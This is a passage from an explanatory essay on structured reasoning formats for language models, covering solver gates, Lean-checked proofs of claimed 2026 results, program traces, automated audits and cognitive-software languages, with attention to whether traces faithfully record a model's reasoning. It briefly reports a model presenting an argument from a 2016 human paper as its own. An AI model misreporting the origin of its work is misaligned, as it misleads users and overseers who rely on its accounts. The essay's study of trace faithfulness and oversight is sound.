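On these figures, passing the gate is a useful sign that an answer is right. This may be partly because the question was easy, since a hard question can produce both muddled steps and a wrong answer. Comparing accepted and rejected runs of the same question would control for difficulty. The relaxed gate also rejects about a third of all correct runs.

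The paper's run counts are inconsistent. Three samples for each of 199 questions make 597 runs, but each row of the table adds up to 1,200, which would fit 200 questions with six runs each. An error in the totals alone can't explain this, because only 140 questions had any run that passed the relaxed gate. With three runs per question, those could supply at most 420 accepted runs, but the paper reports 586.

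Another result is hard to reconcile with the table. When Perrier took the most common answer from all the runs, with no gate, accuracy was 35.7%. With three runs per question, a vote can go wrong only if at most one of the three is right. So if the vote failed on 64.3% of the questions, at most about 57% of the runs could have been correct, but the table shows 63.5%. The gap between accepted and rejected runs is large enough that it may well remain after a recount, but the 87.2% and 40.9% figures are provisional until someone does one.

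### Proof of Thought

An earlier system, described in *Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024), handles questions that involve more than arithmetic. The model writes in a domain-specific language based on JSON, a common text format for storing data under named headings. It declares what kinds of things exist, such as people and equipment, and which functions relate them. It then lists facts, general rules and a claim to test. An interpreter checks the types and translates the file into first-order logic for the Z3 solver. If the file contains an error, the model receives the error message and has up to two more attempts.

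One question asks whether Javier Sotomayor, the high jumper, could jump over the head of an average giraffe. Stripped of its JSON, the model's file amounts to this:

```
Fact:  jump_height(sotomayor) = 2.45
Fact:  height(giraffe) = 5.5
Claim: jump_height(sotomayor) >= height(giraffe)
```

Z3 finds that the three lines cannot all be true, so the system answers no. A reader with no training in logic can see which two heights the answer depends on and look them up. Such a reader can also check general rules. One rule in the paper's workplace examples requires anyone who uses any equipment to wear a hard hat, and a safety officer could see at once that this is too broad.

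The system answers yes whenever Z3 finds that the facts, rules and claim can all be true together, which is much weaker than proving the claim. If the model had left out the giraffe's height, Z3 could assign one, say 2 metres, and the system would answer that Sotomayor could clear the giraffe. To prove a claim, a solver has to add its negation to the facts and rules and show that the combination is impossible.

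This may explain much of the system's poor performance on StrategyQA, the yes/no benchmark on which Faithful Chain-of-Thought also did badly. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions, 82.4% of which produced a program that ran. The system answered yes to 91.4% of the questions whose answer was yes, but also to 54.0% of those whose answer was no. These figures and the reported precision of 58.2% imply that it was right about two thirds of the time, compared with about 55% for answering no to every question. The paper cites an accuracy of 90.2% for Google's PaLM 2, which reasoned in prose.

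The researchers also collected 103 photographs of people in dangerous situations from a Reddit forum about workplace safety. GPT-4 recognized the hazard in 99% to 100% of them when it reasoned in prose, compared with 81.6% for Proof of Thought. Since every photograph showed a hazard, a model that always answered "hazard" would have scored 100%, so the test can't show which method is better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones.

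### The proofs of October 2026

The case for proofs is far stronger in mathematics, where the claim is already precise and doesn't depend on facts that someone has to look up. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, some of them came with a Lean proof, and almost nobody had yet understood any of them. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do so unless P = NP.

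The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted three weeks later. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of n switches obeys every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that the time needed must grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero, and hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false.

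OpenAI's refutation also came with a Lean proof. Only months earlier, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had complained in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact in this field.

### What a reader who cannot follow the proof learns from it

Such a reader learns that the theorem is true and needs to understand only its statement, not the proof. That is more assurance than an expert's approval usually provides. The October release included partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, but a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches, later forced the retraction of that result.

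The reader has to know which statement Lean checked, because it may differ from the one in the paper. Root.cz's Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says that the formal version of the proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, though one that still refutes the hypothesis. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) warns that people who let an AI write their Lean without knowing the language don't know what they have formalized.

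A proof that a machine can check may still be hard for people to read. Formal proofs tend to be much longer than human ones, by a factor of about 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, according to another commenter on Computational Complexity. The prose version may not help much either. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, found OpenAI's paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She had GPT-6 Astra piece together the claims about one component, which were scattered across the paper. By the end of the month, after studying it with several colleagues, she could give talks on the proof. The Lean proof had been available all along, but experts took weeks to find the idea in it. According to Aaronson, Moshkovitz traces the innovation to a new way of encoding data, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test".

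*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) does similar work for one of the algorithms in OpenAI's paper. Its example has three switches and two rules. The first rule requires switch 1 or switch 2 to be on, and the second requires switch 2 or switch 3 to be on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, a computer can't find that total by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying.

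The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The total is now 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule contains only switch 3, so the problem splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 good settings, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses that value and the line's slope, −2, to work back to T = 0, the original problem, and gets 5. In larger problems, the line becomes a curve and the algorithm needs more points, but it still solves versions that split easily into independent parts and extrapolates from them to the original problem.

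Dias and Lima also asked how large a problem must be before the method is faster than trying every setting. OpenAI's general bound contains a constant that the paper never states. If it were 3, the bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dias and Lima then traced the constants through the proof of OpenAI's sharpest bounds. For problems with only a few rules per switch, that proof guarantees no gain until the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) puts the threshold at about 2^6000 switches for a broad class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. None of this conflicts with the theorem, which concerns growth as the problem size goes to infinity. But someone who knew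 only that Lean had accepted the refutation could easily expect faster software.

Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results built on the hypothesis survive almost unchanged. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, so they are consistent with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under that assumption, for instance, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99).

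Anthropic's algorithm gives a second proof that the hypothesis is false. Once Lean has verified a theorem, another proof adds little certainty. A second proof is more useful if it is simpler, because people can follow it, see which parts are essential and reuse them elsewhere.

### A valid proof is not a record of how the model found it

A model could write the two-line `swap` proof from memory, work it out from the types, or try both orders of the pair and keep the one Lean accepts. Lean would accept the same file in all three cases.

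In OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the formal proof was separate from the reasoning that led to the discovery. The model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, according to *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, a Spanish-language report from Enter.co. A formal proof can be much further removed from the reasoning behind it. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lean confirmed the result, but the finished proof does not record what the agents tried.

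A proof can also come with a false account of its origins. One of OpenAI's earlier results, on packing balls in 1,000 or more dimensions, depends on an argument that the model presented as its own. Scientific American reports that the argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by human mathematicians. Lean cannot detect this, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

To check whether the typed programs reflect the model's reasoning, Perrier compares them with the model's prose. In 43% of cases, every operation matched a line of the prose, and in another 38%, at least half did. Perrier treats these matches as evidence of faithfulness, but they show only that two texts from the same model agree. Both texts could leave out the computation that produced the answer.

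The great advantage of a checked proof is that people can trust the answer even if they can't trust the model, so someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore all this. But it matters to an overseer who wants to know what a model is doing and why. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told reporters that he would have preferred a human to find the refutation and explain the thinking behind it. He and the two colleagues leading the independent review already had the Lean proof, but Enter.co reports that they also asked OpenAI for all of its raw data.

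## The view that named steps are enough, even if nothing runs them

Programs and proofs need steps that a computer can carry out or check. Many useful steps aren't of that kind, such as deciding that a cauliflower is a vegetable and a chair isn't. Cohen and Cohen argue that such a step is still worth writing down in a fixed form, with a name, typed inputs and a typed output, even if only a language model can perform it. Their main example, from a benchmark of 23 varied tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, is the question of whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is a plausible sentence. Answering it requires knowing that Cazorla plays soccer and that touchdowns belong to American football. Nobody can write a short Python function that returns the right sport for any athlete or phrase, but a strong model can usually identify it. Their method, Program Trace Prompting, therefore has the model write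 the log of a program even though nobody could write the whole program.

### A program that only has to work on the examples

The model learns the format from sample logs that a real program produces. For each task, Cohen and Cohen wrote a small Python program they call a mock, software testers' term for a stand-in that imitates a more complicated system. The sports mock has one step that splits the sentence into a player and an action, one that names the sport for each, and one that compares the two sports. The mock only has to work on the sample questions, so the second step looks up each sport in a short list containing "Santi Cazorla", "scored a touchdown" and the few other phrases needed for the samples.

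Running the mock prints a log. With one line per step, the log for Cazorla amounts to this:

```
analyze_sentence('Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown')
    -> 'Santi Cazorla', 'scored a touchdown'
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')       -> 'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown')  -> 'American football and rugby'
consistent_sports('soccer', 'American football and rugby') -> False
```

Cohen and Cohen then remove the code and keep the logs and each step's name, input and output types, and one-line description. In the prompt, they tell the model that parts of the program are hidden and ask it to predict what the program would print for a new sentence.

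Hiding the code matters because the mock's comparison step only tests whether two pieces of text are identical. This gives the right result on the samples, but it would wrongly reject "basketball" and "NBA basketball" as a match. The model is given only a description of the step, which is to check whether the two sports overlap in meaning, and it can follow that description on sentences where the mock would fail.

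The method still requires someone to write a mock for every task and decide, for example, whether the sport should be a single piece of text or a list. Cohen and Cohen set aside 60 questions per task to guide these choices and kept the rest for testing.

### What the format costs in accuracy

The models followed the format almost perfectly. Cohen and Cohen found that 99.3% of steps were well formed and 98.6% of inputs and outputs had the right type, and they found no made-up step names. Most syntax errors came from quotation marks inside a piece of text.

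Accuracy hardly changed on average. The researchers developed the prompts on a mid-2024 version of Anthropic's Sonnet, and on new questions it got 86.4% right with named steps and 85.5% with the prose prompts they were based on. The difference was statistically significant on five of the 23 tasks:

| Task | Prose, % correct | Named steps, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Putting adjectives in the usual English order | 85.8 | 97.9 |
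| Multi-step arithmetic | 73.7 | 87.9 |
| Closing a row of open brackets | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Working out the order of objects from clues | 96.3 | 87.9 |
| Naming a shape from drawing commands | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 85.5 | 86.4 |

So the format is not neutral on every task, but the gains and losses roughly cancel out. (The averages leave out questions where either method failed to produce a usable answer, for instance because the model refused or ran out of space. This affected no more than 15% of any task.)

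Weaker models lost more accuracy with named steps. Cohen and Cohen tried five open models on six of the tasks. The best fell from 92.0% with prose to 89.2% with named steps, and the other four lost between 9 and 13 points. One proprietary model dropped from 92.6% to 68.0%. The model has to predict the output of a half-hidden program as well as answer the question, and if it struggles with the prediction, it is less likely to answer correctly.

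### Finding the step that went wrong

Named steps give a reader a place to look for the mistake. Cohen and Cohen read 30 traces per task and marked the first clearly wrong step in each trace that led to a wrong answer. They call it a local error when a step returns the wrong output for its inputs. In one version of the Cazorla trace, the model names his sport as rugby, the comparison step finds that rugby matches "NFL football and rugby", and the answer is yes.

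A trace can also be wrong when every step is correct for its inputs. In another version, the model correctly names Cazorla's sport as soccer but then passes "rugby" to the comparison step. That step returns a match, which is correct for the two sports it received. Cohen and Cohen call this a non-local error, because the fault is in how the steps fit together. The most common non-local error was copying a value from the wrong place.

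Local errors spoiled 9.1% of the traces and non-local errors 2.6%. The researchers say that even careful annotators find non-local errors hard to spot, but an audit can catch many of those that involve copying. A short program can check whether each input to a step appears earlier in the trace, and it would flag "rugby" because that word does not appear there on its own. A format check cannot catch local errors such as the wrong sport for Cazorla, which a reader who follows soccer sees at once. Local errors made up 78% of the total, so the format makes most of the mistakes in this experiment easier for a reader to find, but checking the format alone would not detect them.

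### Trace entropy

Non-local errors should be more common when a task requires a different sequence of steps for each question, because the model then has to work out the sequence as well as perform the steps. To test this, Cohen and Cohen stripped the inputs and outputs from each trace, which leaves a pattern of step names. They then measured how varied the patterns are within a task, using entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability:

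```
H = − Σ p(t) log p(t)
```

Here p(t) is the share of traces that have pattern t, and the sum runs over all the patterns. If every trace has the same pattern, H is 0. With logarithms to base 2, two equally common patterns give an H of 1, and eight give 3.

A task with more steps can have lower entropy. Tracking objects as people swap them takes ten steps, always the same ten, so the entropy is 0. Evaluating a true-or-false expression takes about seven steps on average, but their order depends on the expression, and the entropy is 4.33.

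Cohen and Cohen report that, across the 23 tasks, the rate of non-local errors has a correlation of 0.51 with entropy but only 0.04 with the average number of steps. They conclude that models make these errors because a strategy is complicated, not because it is long.

The second figure appears to be a mistake. The paper's step counts and error rates for the 23 tasks give a correlation of 0.51 for length too. Both correlations depend heavily on one task, closing brackets, which has long traces, high entropy and by far the most non-local errors. Without it, they fall to about 0.38 for entropy and 0.16 for length. Entropy may well be the better predictor, but the evidence is weak because there were only 18 non-local errors, 15 of them in three tasks, and the two tasks with the highest entropy had none.

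### Training a model to write named steps

Every prompt for this method has to include the descriptions and sample logs, and weaker models follow it badly. Leng and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which they call a semi-structured reasoning model, to write such traces by default. Its traces look like Python and use a limited set of step names for each task.

The model first learned, through supervised training, to reproduce sample traces in the new format. It then wrote its own traces for practice problems, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write traces like those that led to correct answers.

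The useful comparison is with a model that the researchers trained in the same way to reason in prose. The semi-structured model averaged 59.9% and its prose twin 59.1%. It did better on medical calculations, where the task is to apply a formula or a list of rules to a patient's record, and worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (The paper's summary mentions an advantage of nearly ten points, but that is over other models of similar size, which had different training.)

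A difference of 0.8 points is no reason to think that named steps make a model more accurate. It does suggest that the losses Cohen and Cohen saw in small models came from having to learn the format from a prompt, not from the format itself. The split between tasks is also plausible, because a medical score has a known list of steps that a fixed vocabulary can name, while a hard physics question may need a step that isn't on the list.

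### A structured audit, worked through

The format is meant to let ordinary programs test the traces. Leng and colleagues wrote what they call structured audits, each of which checks for one kind of suspicious pattern in one kind of task.

Take CURB-65, a score that doctors use to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point for each of five signs: confusion, a high level of urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A semi-structured trace might look roughly like this:

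```
list_rules('CURB-65') -> [confusion, urea, breathing, pressure, age]
check_rule('confusion', record) -> 0
check_rule('urea', record)      -> 1
check_rule('breathing', record) -> 0
check_rule('age', record)       -> 1
add_points([0, 1, 0, 1])        -> 2
```

The audit counts five rules returned by the first step but only four steps named `check_rule`, so it flags the trace. The model never checked the patient's blood pressure. If the pressure is normal, the score of 2 is still correct, but the same omission could make the next patient's score too low.

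Running the same test on prose would require a person or another language model to decide which sentences count as checking a rule. With named steps, the test takes a few lines of code and gives the same result every time. It would be slightly better if it compared the names as well as the counts, since a model that checks confusion twice and skips blood pressure still makes five checks.

This audit would catch the skipped rule, one of the three mistakes in the medical example that Leng and colleagues use to motivate their work. A second audit could require a unit-conversion step wherever a rule needs one. Neither audit would detect the remaining mistake, testing a rule against the wrong measurement, because the step is present and its result has the right type.

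Leng and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on traces that passed each audit with its accuracy on traces that failed. They found that an answer can be more likely to be wrong when its trace fails an audit, but this depended on the audit. One that tested arithmetic failed 49% of the time, and the answers were no less accurate when it failed.

The audit may have been too strict and rejected harmless differences, such as rounding. It is also possible that the sums were wrong but the model did not depend on them, in which case the trace was a poor record of how the model got its answers. Either way, using the audit as a filter would have discarded about half of the traces for no benefit. An audit can measure the text exactly without showing which answers to trust, so each audit needs to be tested against known answers before anyone relies on it.

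### What a well-formed trace can hide

Audits can also pass a trace that is wrong. Measuring how often this happens requires problems whose correct steps are already known, which real medical records don't provide. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a benchmark of school-style word problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which. They trained small models, about 2% the size of the one Leng and colleagues trained, to write one named quantity per step.

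Their checker tests whether each name is defined in the trace before it is used, each step uses the right inputs, the arithmetic is correct, and the last step defines the quantity in the question. Only the input test requires the generator's record. Someone could write the other three as audits for other tasks.

On problems no longer than those in training, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces passed every syntax and arithmetic test and failed only because a step used the wrong inputs.

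One of the paper's examples shows how hard such an error can be to notice. To solve a problem about salt marshes, a model has to find the number of organs in each manatee by adding the number of salivary glands and the number of ilea (parts of the gut). A faulty step could use the number of manatees in each marsh instead of the number of glands in each manatee. Both numbers are 21, so the sum would still be right. The step would also pass the check suggested above for copying errors, which tests whether each input appears earlier in the trace, because 21 appears earlier. Even the full checker does not test which operation a step uses, so a trace can pass all four tests and end in a wrong answer.

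These models were trained only on valid traces, and nothing rewarded them for hiding mistakes. Their traces became less reliable only because the problems became harder. This is a problem for audits, because people most want to rely on them when a model is given an unfamiliar task.

In a further experiment, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words and symbols in the sentences of the training traces. The resulting model never wrote a trace that passed the checker, yet it answered 99.9% of the ordinary problems correctly. On the hardest problems it scored 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. This is a more extreme version of the arithmetic audit, because every trace failed and the check therefore could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

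A task with a standard procedure allows a much stricter audit. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) chose eight such tasks, including finding the prime factors of a number and listing every arrangement of a set of items. They told models exactly how to write each step, generated the correct trace with a program, and compared the models' traces with it using simple rules. The comparison shows whether a step is wrong and how. A model may refer to the twelfth letter of a ten-letter word, skip part of the search, return to the wrong branch after a dead end, or state a conclusion that its own steps contradict.

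Some of these faults would be tedious to find in prose. In the 24 Game, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it answered 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). The answer is correct, but a program can count how many times the model repeated the failed line. If a program can write the whole correct trace for a task, though, the task doesn't need a language model. The method is good for studying how models reason, but it wouldn't help with questions like the Santi Cazorla example.

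### Audits that learn what is normal

Structured audits need someone to think of each possible fault in advance. Leng and colleagues also tried typicality audits, which learn from examples what a normal trace looks like. Like trace entropy, these audits start from the pattern of step names. A statistical model fitted to many traces estimates how probable each pattern is, and the audit flags traces with improbable patterns.

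In the sports task, nearly every trace splits the sentence, names two sports and compares them. A trace that went straight from the sentence to the verdict would stand out, and a reader would have good reason to distrust it. Nobody would have to write a rule requiring both sports to be named.

An audit that looks only at step names gives the same score to the correct Cazorla trace, the one that makes him a rugby player and the one that passes on the wrong sport, because all three contain the same steps in the same order. The audit also needs traces that vary. Five of the 23 tasks in Cohen and Cohen's experiments had an entropy of 0, meaning that every trace had the same pattern, so none was less typical than the others.

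Leng and colleagues found that typicality did help to identify errors in the traces of their trained model. It failed on a model that they had only prompted to use the format. An audit that works on one model may therefore have to be fitted and tested again for the next, even if both write the same notation. (Statistical treatment of traces can go well beyond this. In Copper, a language from Feng, Garg and colleagues, each reasoning step is a random variable.)

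An obvious use for any audit is to discard the flagged traces and have the model try again. Leng and colleagues tested this, and it brought no clear gain over taking the model's first answer. A little algebra shows why that can happen even if the audit is informative. Suppose the audit flags a share f of the traces, that a share a of the flagged answers were right, and that a share r of the second attempts at those questions are right. Then:

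```
change in accuracy = f × (r − a)
```

Retrying the flagged questions raises accuracy only if the second attempts are right more often than the first. Flagged answers may be worse than the rest because the audit mostly flags hard questions, in which case the second attempt will be about as bad as the first. If a fifth of the traces are flagged, and accuracy on those questions rises from 40% on the first attempt to 45% on the second, overall accuracy rises by one percentage point. The audit could still be useful if the flagged cases went to a person, who might get many more of them right.

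### Forms for a model to fill in

A looser version of the idea drops the parser and keeps the required steps. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had models fill in a form with headings. The main task was to decide whether two patches (small changes to a piece of software) would pass and fail the same tests. The models could read the software but not run it. Before drawing a conclusion, a model had to state what each patch changed and predict the result of each test under each patch, with a reason.

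One case compared two patches meant to print the last two digits of a year. For the year 476, both seem to print 76, and a model that reasoned freely said they were equivalent. A model using the form looked up `format`, the function that the first patch uses, and found that this software has its own version, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch would crash.

The form raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 deliberately difficult pairs. The model also took more steps as it went through the files, an average of 28 instead of 10. Ugare and Chandra did not test a model that took 28 steps without the form, so part of the gain may come from the extra reading. That hardly matters in practice if the form causes the extra reading.

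The results on other tasks were mixed:

| Task | Model | Free reasoning, % correct | With the form, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a patch with a known solution (200 pairs) | Opus 4.5 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Answering questions about code (15 questions) | Opus 4.5 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Finding the lines that cause a bug (90 bugs, five guesses) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
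| | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Ugare and Chandra call the completed form a certificate and say that a model filling one in can't skip cases or make unsupported claims, but their own error analysis contradicts this. Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, although the form required tracing, and when it couldn't see a function's code, it sometimes guessed from the name. On one code question, a model using the form traced five functions thoroughly but missed later code that already handled the problem, and it gave a confident wrong answer. A form can require an entry under every heading, but without a parser or an audit, nothing checks whether the entries are even there. The researchers acknowledge that their certificates can't be checked automatically, and they graded only the final answers. They hope people will find the forms easier to review than a full record of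 the model's work, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

### Cognitive BASIC

*Cognitive BASIC* (Kramer, 2025) goes furthest in imitating a programming language. In BASIC, a language from the 1960s, every line has a number and the computer runs the lines in order unless a line makes it jump to another. In Kramer's version, a person writes the program and the language model takes the place of the computer. A file in plain English explains what each command does, such as extracting facts from a text, looking for contradictions between them or resolving those contradictions. After each line, the model writes out its current memory, which has separate places for facts, rules, contradictions, resolutions and the text it is working on.

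Kramer tested a ten-line program on 25 short texts, each of which contained a contradiction, such as two different opening times for the same place. The program extracts the facts, looks for conflicts and, if it finds any, jumps to the line that resolves them. Three open models ran it, and the table shows how many of the 25 texts each one got right:

| Model | Extracted the facts | Found the conflict | Resolved it | All three |
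|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 25 | 21 | 20 | 20 |

The trace does one thing that supporters of named steps want, which is to show where gpt-oss failed. The model read the texts well enough but failed at noticing the contradictions, and a single score for the final answer would have hidden this. But the test is small and doesn't include a comparison with a model simply asked in prose to find and resolve the contradiction. Every text contained a contradiction, so the test also can't measure how often a model would report one that isn't there. Kramer excluded models with 1 to 3 billion parameters after early trials because they did not follow the program reliably.

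Kramer describes the language as deterministic, but a model that simulates an interpreter isn't as strict as a real one. For example, line six of the test program uses the ADD command to store conflicts, although the instruction list defines ADD only for facts and rules, and line five should already have stored the conflicts. A conventional interpreter that followed the list would stop with an error or store them twice. A language model can infer what the programmer meant and continue, so the printed program is not a reliable record of what the model did.

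The model has the same freedom in every format where it writes the whole trace. When it fills in the output of `sport_for('scored a touchdown')`, it can see the rest of the trace, including Cazorla's name, and nothing confines it to the stated input. Cohen and Cohen devised a test for steps that depend on more than their inputs. A stricter remedy is to hide the rest of the text from the model. Cohen, Kajiyama and Cohen (2026) define "pseudo-tools", steps that call a language model separately and show it only a restricted part of the context. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) run each typed step as its own call and have a fixed program check the output. In both systems, ordinary software controls what the model sees at each step.

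## The view that people should write the program and the model fill in the steps

If ordinary software controls what a model sees at each step, it can also set which steps happen and in what order. On this view, a person writes the program, which calls the model only for small jobs that ordinary code can't do, such as picking out the question in a customer's email. Unlike in the tool-using systems described earlier, where the model writes the code and decides when to run it, the model can't change the plan, and an overseer can read it before anything runs.

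The most ambitious version came from Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on AI safety.

### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) objects to the usual way of making AI more capable, which is to train larger networks that nobody understands. The company calls computation that nobody understands "Magic", and it wanted to use as little of it as possible and record where each piece was and why it was there. This idea was inspired by Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors except in code the programmer has marked "unsafe", so someone looking for such an error knows to start there. Similarly, an engineer should be able to point to every place where a system depends on a neural network.

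The systems would also imitate the steps of human reasoning (hence "emulation"), though not the workings of the brain. Conjecture reasoned that existing laws and institutions can cope with human abilities, but may fail if a system's abilities go far beyond human level without anyone noticing. The company's proposed test was that the systems should be able to replace the people in any plan that relies on people, without changing the outcome much. It did not promise systems that share human values, or protection against a malicious user. It withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

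*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) makes the fuller case for this view. Gabe Alfour and Connor Leahy, who was then Conjecture's chief executive, use "cognitive software" to mean programs for jobs that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but couldn't write as ordinary code.

Leahy and Alfour say nobody can test one part of a neural network on its own, whereas engineers can do this even with the code of Oracle's database. They retell a former employee's story that this code is so tangled that engineers have to run millions of tests after changing a single line.

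They also argue that readable code makes people accountable. If someone at Facebook added a line of code that made members of an ethnic minority less prominent, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, but the company can blame the algorithm if a trained network has the same bias.

This argument covers only the part of a system that people write. A ranking program could be a few readable lines, one of which calls a model to score each post for quality. If the model gives low scores to posts in a minority's dialect, the court will know which step to investigate but not who is responsible for the bias.

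### What Conjecture built

Conjecture built Tactics, a web platform for writing and hosting short programs, and a language for it called CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics. The roadmap's first example is a single line:

```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

The `$do` command sends the text to a language model, and the program stores the reply under the name on the left. Ltac, a language for writing proofs in the proof checker Coq, inspired CTAC. In Ltac, `try` attempts a step and restores the proof to its earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted equally short commands for supervising a model, such as one that examines the latest steps and, if something has gone wrong, pauses the program until a person has looked. They described CTAC as an early proof of concept, far from complete.

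People could review a program before it ran, while it ran, and afterwards from its trace. On *Tactics*, a page for business customers, Conjecture advertised the ability to review every step.

There is little published evidence. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) wrote that a Cognitive Emulation system told to do ten simple tasks in order would do them every time, and that if it could do a task once, it could repeat it any number of times without error. He mentioned the company's first business customers but gave no data, and the roadmap published later that year contains no test results.

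The claim is also very strong. If a system does each task correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes all ten tasks correctly with probability p^10. At 99% per task, that is about 90%. Even at 99.9% per task, a system that went through the list 100 times would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. A fixed program can guarantee that the system attempts the tasks in the right order, but not that the model does each one correctly.

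In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. This leaves the idea without its main developer, but it is only weak evidence about the idea itself, because companies close for many reasons.

### A small language leaves fewer ways to be wrong

Some software engineers hold a related view for practical reasons. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) describes a slightly different division of labour, in which people design a small language and the model writes programs in it. Unlike a general-purpose language such as Java, a small language offers few ways to express the same intention, so a handful of examples is enough to show a model how to use it. It also usually comes with a compiler or other checker that rejects malformed programs.

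Joshi's main example is Tickloom, a framework he wrote for building and testing systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. In one such system, when the copies disagree, the value with the latest timestamp wins. This goes wrong if one server's clock is fast. Without the Java punctuation, his test of that fault amounts to this:

```
Servers: Athens (clock at 1,000), Byzantium (clock at 2,000), Cyrene
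Alice uses Athens. Bob uses Byzantium.
1. Bob writes "B"
2. Alice writes "A"
3. A reader should get "B"
```

Alice wrote last, but Bob's value has the later timestamp, so the system discards hers. The same test in plain Java must also specify when to advance the simulated clock and how to encode the text, and a model could get any of these details subtly wrong. Joshi has already settled them in the small language. The compiler also rejects a test that gives an action before naming the client who performs it. The error message points to the faulty step, so the model can correct it without human help.

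If a model swapped the two clocks and changed the expected result to "A", the test would still compile and pass. But it would no longer reproduce the fault, because the last write would win, as it should. A person is much more likely to notice this in five lines than in a page of Java.

Shorter programs can also leave out choices that matter. Joshi's Java version connects the reader to the server Athens, while the short version doesn't specify a server for the reader. The omission doesn't affect this test, because each read queries a majority of the servers, but in another of his tests the result depends on which servers a reader can reach.

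Joshi relies on his own experience and reports no measurements. He points out that large models have already seen many small languages in training, and wonders how smaller models would handle a new one. Codex had problems with Datalog in tests by Lyu and colleagues, which suggests that unfamiliarity can cancel out the benefit of a small vocabulary, at least for older models. Joshi also says that a language takes effort to design and maintain, and that its advantage lasts only while a few examples are enough to convey the language. Well-named functions in an ordinary language provide some of the same benefit for less work.

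### A three-step workflow and its log

In *Taming Large Language Models via Scripted Interactions*, Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a language for people who build models into other software. They had not built the language when they wrote the paper. A script would control what the model sees in each call and restrict what it can write in reply. Before picking each next word, the interpreter would rule out any that the script forbids. For example, if the script allowed only "yes" and "no", the model couldn't return anything else.

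One of their examples is a chat program that searches for relevant documents before it answers. A shop could adapt it to handle this email: "The lamp I bought six weeks ago was cracked when I opened it. Can I return it?" Suppose the shop has a returns policy that allows 30 days, a damage policy that allows 90 days, and a delivery policy. The program might be:

```
question = ask("State the customer's question.", email)

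useful = []
for policy in policies:
    if ask("Is this policy relevant? yes/no", question, policy) == "yes":
        useful.append(policy)
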